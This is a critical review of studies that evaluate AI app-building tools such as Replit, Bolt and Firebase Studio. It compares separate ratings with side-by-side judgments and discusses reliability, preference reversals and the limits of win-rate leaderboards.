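In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz and colleagues collected separate ratings and side-by-side judgments from the same people. In September 2025 they gave 96 prompts to Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio and kept one application per tool and prompt, 288 in all. The prompts covered six fields, including healthcare and education, and varied in difficulty, complexity and how much they specified. The researchers sent no follow-up requests and did not edit the code.

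They recruited participants through an online survey platform and did not require any technical background. Participants judged each pair of applications in three steps:

1. They used the first application for a set task, such as adding the drug lisinopril to a medication list for 9:00 AM. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how clear the application's purpose was and how easy the task was.
2. They did the same with the second application.
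3. They saw both side by side and answered four questions: which had the more appealing visual style, which style suited the task better, which was easier to use overall, and which they trusted more. The five possible answers ran from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, with "no preference" in the middle.

The survey had a 15-minute limit, and participants in the final sample averaged 9.7 comparisons. That left about a minute and a half per pair, including time to answer the questions, which is rarely enough to notice faults such as lost data.

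### Screening and the check on loading failures

The researchers discarded three-quarters of the participants:

| Stage | Participants | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 828 | 4,410 |
| After checks on time and speed | 404 | 3,751 |
| After a control task | 205 | 1,986 |
| Only pairs in which both applications loaded | not given | 1,071 |

The first checks removed people who spent less than 12.5 minutes on the survey or completed 20 or more comparisons. The control task paired Wikipedia's front page with a page that did not load. Participants had to report that only Wikipedia had appeared, and they failed if they rated Wikipedia as unclear or hard to search.

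About half of the remaining participants failed the control task. That is a high rate, but the task was unrelated to the three tools, so it's unlikely to have favored one of them. It also seems to have screened out careless participants. Participants reported that both applications had loaded in 61.3 percent of comparisons before this step and 53.9 percent afterward. We would expect such a drop if some of the excluded people had been clicking "both" without looking.

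The paper's participant numbers are inconsistent. In the text, the researchers report recruiting 282 people, but the screening table starts with 828 and the table of participants' backgrounds covers 999. The paper does not explain the differences. The background data are anonymous, and the researchers could not match them to the final 205 participants, so readers don't know those participants' ages or technical experience.

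To check the reports of loading failures, the researchers had a program request each application's web address and look for visible content in a browser. The program and the participants agreed on 254 of the 288 applications, with a kappa of 0.69. They differed most on Firebase. The program counted 84.4 percent of its applications as working, while participants reported that 68.2 percent had appeared. Some pages may have loaded too slowly or come up broken.

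This audit is good evidence that participants looked at the screen. Ortiz and colleagues overstate the result when they also take it as strong evidence that the ratings are not random, because someone who reliably notices a blank page may still answer carelessly about trust.

The comparison results exclude all 915 comparisons in which at least one application failed to load. This was reasonable because the researchers had to repackage the applications to run on their own company's cloud service, which may have caused some of the failures. But it means the win rates describe only applications that loaded, and so leave out the worst functional fault an application can have.

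### The order of the tools reverses

For ease of use, the two methods ranked the three tools in opposite orders:

| Tool | Ease, rated alone (1 to 5) | Won on ease | Won on trust | Won on visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebase Studio | 3.68 | 42.5% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| Bolt | 3.81 | 31.7% | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Replit | 3.85 | 26.0% | 22.7% | 28.9% |

The separate scores come from a mixed-effects model that adjusts for severity, prompt difficulty and the order of the two applications. Firebase also won most often on whether the style suited the task. The tools were almost level in the separate ratings for clarity of purpose, at 3.92 for Firebase, 3.95 for Bolt and 3.96 for Replit.

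Each tool's win rate for ease is the share of its own comparisons that it won, and the rest were losses or ties, so it is a coincidence that the rates add up to 100.2 percent. The win rates and the number of comparisons per tool imply that participants had no preference on ease in about a third of the comparisons.

Firebase's lead was also smaller than it appears from the win rates. On the logarithmic Bradley-Terry scale, Firebase scored 0.135 for ease and Replit scored −0.134. The difference of 0.269 corresponds to a 57 percent chance that a participant would prefer Firebase to Replit. By the researchers' measure of effect size, every difference between two tools was small or negligible.

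The separate ratings are weak evidence too. The paper reports four tests of them, and only one was significant: Firebase scored 0.13 lower than Bolt (p = 0.029). With four tests, a p-value that low is not very surprising even if the tools are equal. The paper compares each tool only with Bolt, so it gives no p-value for the larger gap of 0.17 between Firebase and Replit.

Ortiz and colleagues then combine both kinds of results into one leaderboard, which ranks Firebase first, Bolt second and Replit third. The separate ratings have the reverse order for both clarity and ease, although they describe the order in the leaderboard's caption as consistent across all their statistical approaches. The combined score hides this reversal, which is the study's most interesting result.

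### Are only side-by-side judgments reliable?

The paper concludes that separate assessments can't distinguish the tools and that side-by-side comparisons are "the only reliable methodology" for a benchmark of this kind. The separate ratings did show a significant difference in ease, which contradicts the first claim. The second claim has some support, since the comparisons revealed differences on all four questions with less data (1,071 comparisons against 2,953 separate ratings). But this shows that the comparisons are more sensitive, which doesn't necessarily make them more reliable.

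The paper doesn't report how far the raters agreed under either method, which readers would need to know to judge reliability. The researchers probably had the data to calculate it. Three tools and 96 prompts make 288 possible pairs, so each pair had almost four usable comparisons on average. The paper may also overstate the statistical significance of the comparisons, because the 205 participants made about five usable comparisons each and it doesn't describe any adjustment for repeated judgments by the same person in its Bradley-Terry model.

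Participants also answered different questions in the two stages. After using one application, they rated how easy "this task" was. After using both, they chose the application that was easier "overall". A page can make one task slightly slower and still seem easier as a whole, so both answers could be right. The researchers didn't ask about trust or visual appeal in the separate-rating stage, so the study can't show that separate ratings fail on those qualities.

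The comparison always came last, after participants had used both applications and knew what the task involved. The separate ratings also include applications whose counterpart failed to load, while the comparisons don't. A fairer test would use the same wording and analyze the same applications in both stages, and would have half the participants compare the applications before rating them.

Even a perfectly consistent preference might be wrong about ease of use. With both pages in view, participants could easily have judged ease by appearance, and Firebase also won on appearance. The paper doesn't report how many people completed the task or how long they took, which would have provided some outside evidence about which method was more accurate.

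Psychologists have long known that preferences can reverse in this way. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews the evidence. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Conversable Economist, 2018) gives a well-known example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which one dictionary has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another has 10,000 entries and is like new. People who see only one of the dictionaries tend to value the intact one more, while people who see both prefer the one with more entries.

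*The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) explains such reversals by how easy each quality is to judge alone. Anybody can see that a dictionary's torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Something similar may have happened with Firebase if its strengths were hard to appreciate without another application next to it, but the study offers no way to check this.

For the dictionaries, the side-by-side judgment seems better, because the number of entries matters more than the cover. But comparison can also draw attention to a difference that hardly matters in use. The salon's customers will see only one booking page, so a separate rating is closer to their experience. The salon owner choosing between two tools is more like the participants who judged side by side.

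### No result for perceived completeness

The abstract of *From Prompt to Product* lists perceived completeness among the qualities the study assessed, and an appendix mentions it as one of the side-by-side questions. But the paper's full list of questions does not include it, and the paper reports no result for it. The researchers may have dropped the question or left out the answers.

The same appendix describes having people do one task in both applications as a direct comparison of functional completeness. Ratings of how easy that task was are poor evidence of completeness, because an application can handle one task well but lack every other function requested in the prompt. The study therefore provides evidence about ease, trust and looks, but doesn't show which tool builds the most complete applications.

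### Expert comparisons in UI-Bench

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) relied entirely on side-by-side comparisons of websites and web applications, 300 in all, produced with ten tools from 30 prompts. The 194 raters, mostly designers, web developers and researchers, made 4,075 choices by answering one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?"

The interface hid the tools' names, randomized which site appeared on the left, and required raters to view each page in full before voting. Since 89 percent of the raters had never used an AI tool to make an application or website, few could have recognized a tool by its style. Raters could not declare a tie, so those with no preference had to guess, which adds noise.

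Ten tools make 45 possible pairs for each prompt, or 1,350 across all 30 prompts. Jung and colleagues had software choose pairs partly by how uncertain the ranking still was. They scored the tools with TrueSkill, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that updates two ratings after each comparison and tracks the uncertainty of each. Orchids came first with a win rate of 67.5 percent and a rating of 30.1, and Replit came last with 38.9 percent and 21.0. The 95 percent interval for Orchids ran from 26.6 to 33.6 and overlapped with those of the next seven tools, so the order near the top is less certain than it looks on the leaderboard.

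Jung and colleagues wisely limit their conclusions to visual craft, although the question about delivery to a client seems to cover function as well. Raters had to look at the whole page but did not have to complete a task on it. The researchers also allowed each tool a second attempt and some repairs until a page displayed, which removed the worst failures from this study too. Another problem is that Figma Make, which came second, got shortened prompts because it accepts only 500 characters.

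Bolt and Replit were in both UI-Bench and *From Prompt to Product*, and the two studies generated their applications within about six weeks of each other. Bolt did better than Replit on looks in both, although the prompts and raters were different. This is some evidence that side-by-side judgments of appearance are repeatable. UI-Bench offers no similar check on ease of use, where the two methods disagreed.

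### Evidence from other fields

Several studies have tested the two methods on the same material, and they generally found somewhat higher agreement for comparisons.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings both separately and side by side. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time or chose the better of two. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Kucherenko and two colleagues, 2021), people judged how human-like the gestures of animated characters were.

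| Study | Measure of agreement | Separate | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, paintings | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues, English to German | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Wolfert and Kucherenko, gestures | ICC, average of 12 people | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The first three rows are fair comparisons because the researchers converted the separate judgments into choices between two items before calculating alpha. *WebDevJudge* shows that agreement on choices also depends on how researchers treat ties. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found higher agreement when people compared captions than when they rated them.

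The gesture study is the most useful for judging the claim that only comparisons are reliable. Its two questions were nearly identical, and about half of the 100 participants started with each method. The ratings were less consistent than the comparisons, but both methods led to the same conclusions about which gesture-generating models were better.

In the translation study, asking translators to choose the better text raised agreement only slightly. Agreement on the German texts rose much more, to 0.36, when translators saw two versions side by side and marked the errors in each. They also marked errors that appeared in both versions more consistently. For Chinese to English, they marked such errors the same way 27 percent of the time when they saw the versions separately and 68 percent when they saw them together. For generated applications, this suggests showing raters both versions along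 with a feature list, so that they treat a missing feature, such as a calendar, the same way in each.

Comparisons can take much longer than ratings. The specialists spent about 7 hours rating the paintings and 108 hours comparing them, because each group of 50 paintings required 612 comparisons. In the time the comparisons took, Zhao and colleagues could have collected ratings from about 15 times as many people. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging ratings from two specialists would raise a reliability of 0.31 to about 0.47, well above the 0.37 for a single specialist's comparisons. The specialists also did all their ratings first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them.

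Wolfert and Kucherenko found comparisons slightly faster, taking 25 seconds per pair against 31 for two separate ratings. They recommend comparisons for only a few systems and ratings for more than three, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. Software takes longer to try than a short video, so each extra pair would add more reviewing time.

### Better is not always good

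Side-by-side judgments show how tools compare with one another, but not whether any of them is good enough to use. If Tool A's salon booking page loses half of the bookings and Tool B's loses all of them, raters will prefer Tool A every time, giving it a 100 percent win rate even though no salon could use it. Bradley-Terry strengths have the same limitation, because multiplying every strength by ten leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. UI-Bench had no websites by human designers, so Orchids' first place is no evidence that its pages would satisfy a client.

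Some studies let raters reject both options. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), people played two AI-generated browser games and voted for one, a tie or "both bad". The study's Bradley-Terry score counts "both bad" as half a win for each game, the same as a tie between two excellent games. Publishing the share of "both bad" votes for each tool would preserve this distinction.

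Another solution is to combine the two methods. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings by comparison, then placed them on the 1-to-5 scale using a few paintings whose ratings the specialists largely agreed on. For generated applications, a count of working features can be used to place the ranked applications on the scale.

A feature count is also necessary because people can strongly prefer one of two programs that work about equally well. In the study by Bai and colleagues, games by Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.8 and 59.4 out of 100 on automated tests of the rules. Yet their expected win rates against an average opponent, based on players' votes, were 26 percent for Kimi K3 and 69 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The tests did not cover what appeared on screen, so players may have had good reasons for their preference, such as better controls. Still, someone who saw only the votes would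 wrongly conclude that one system implemented far more of the requested rules.

Side-by-side comparison does not remove the halo effect and may strengthen it by putting a plain page next to a polished one. Order can also matter if raters tend to favor the application on the left or the one they used last. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by users' choices between data analyses, includes position in its Bradley-Terry model to keep it from affecting the rankings.
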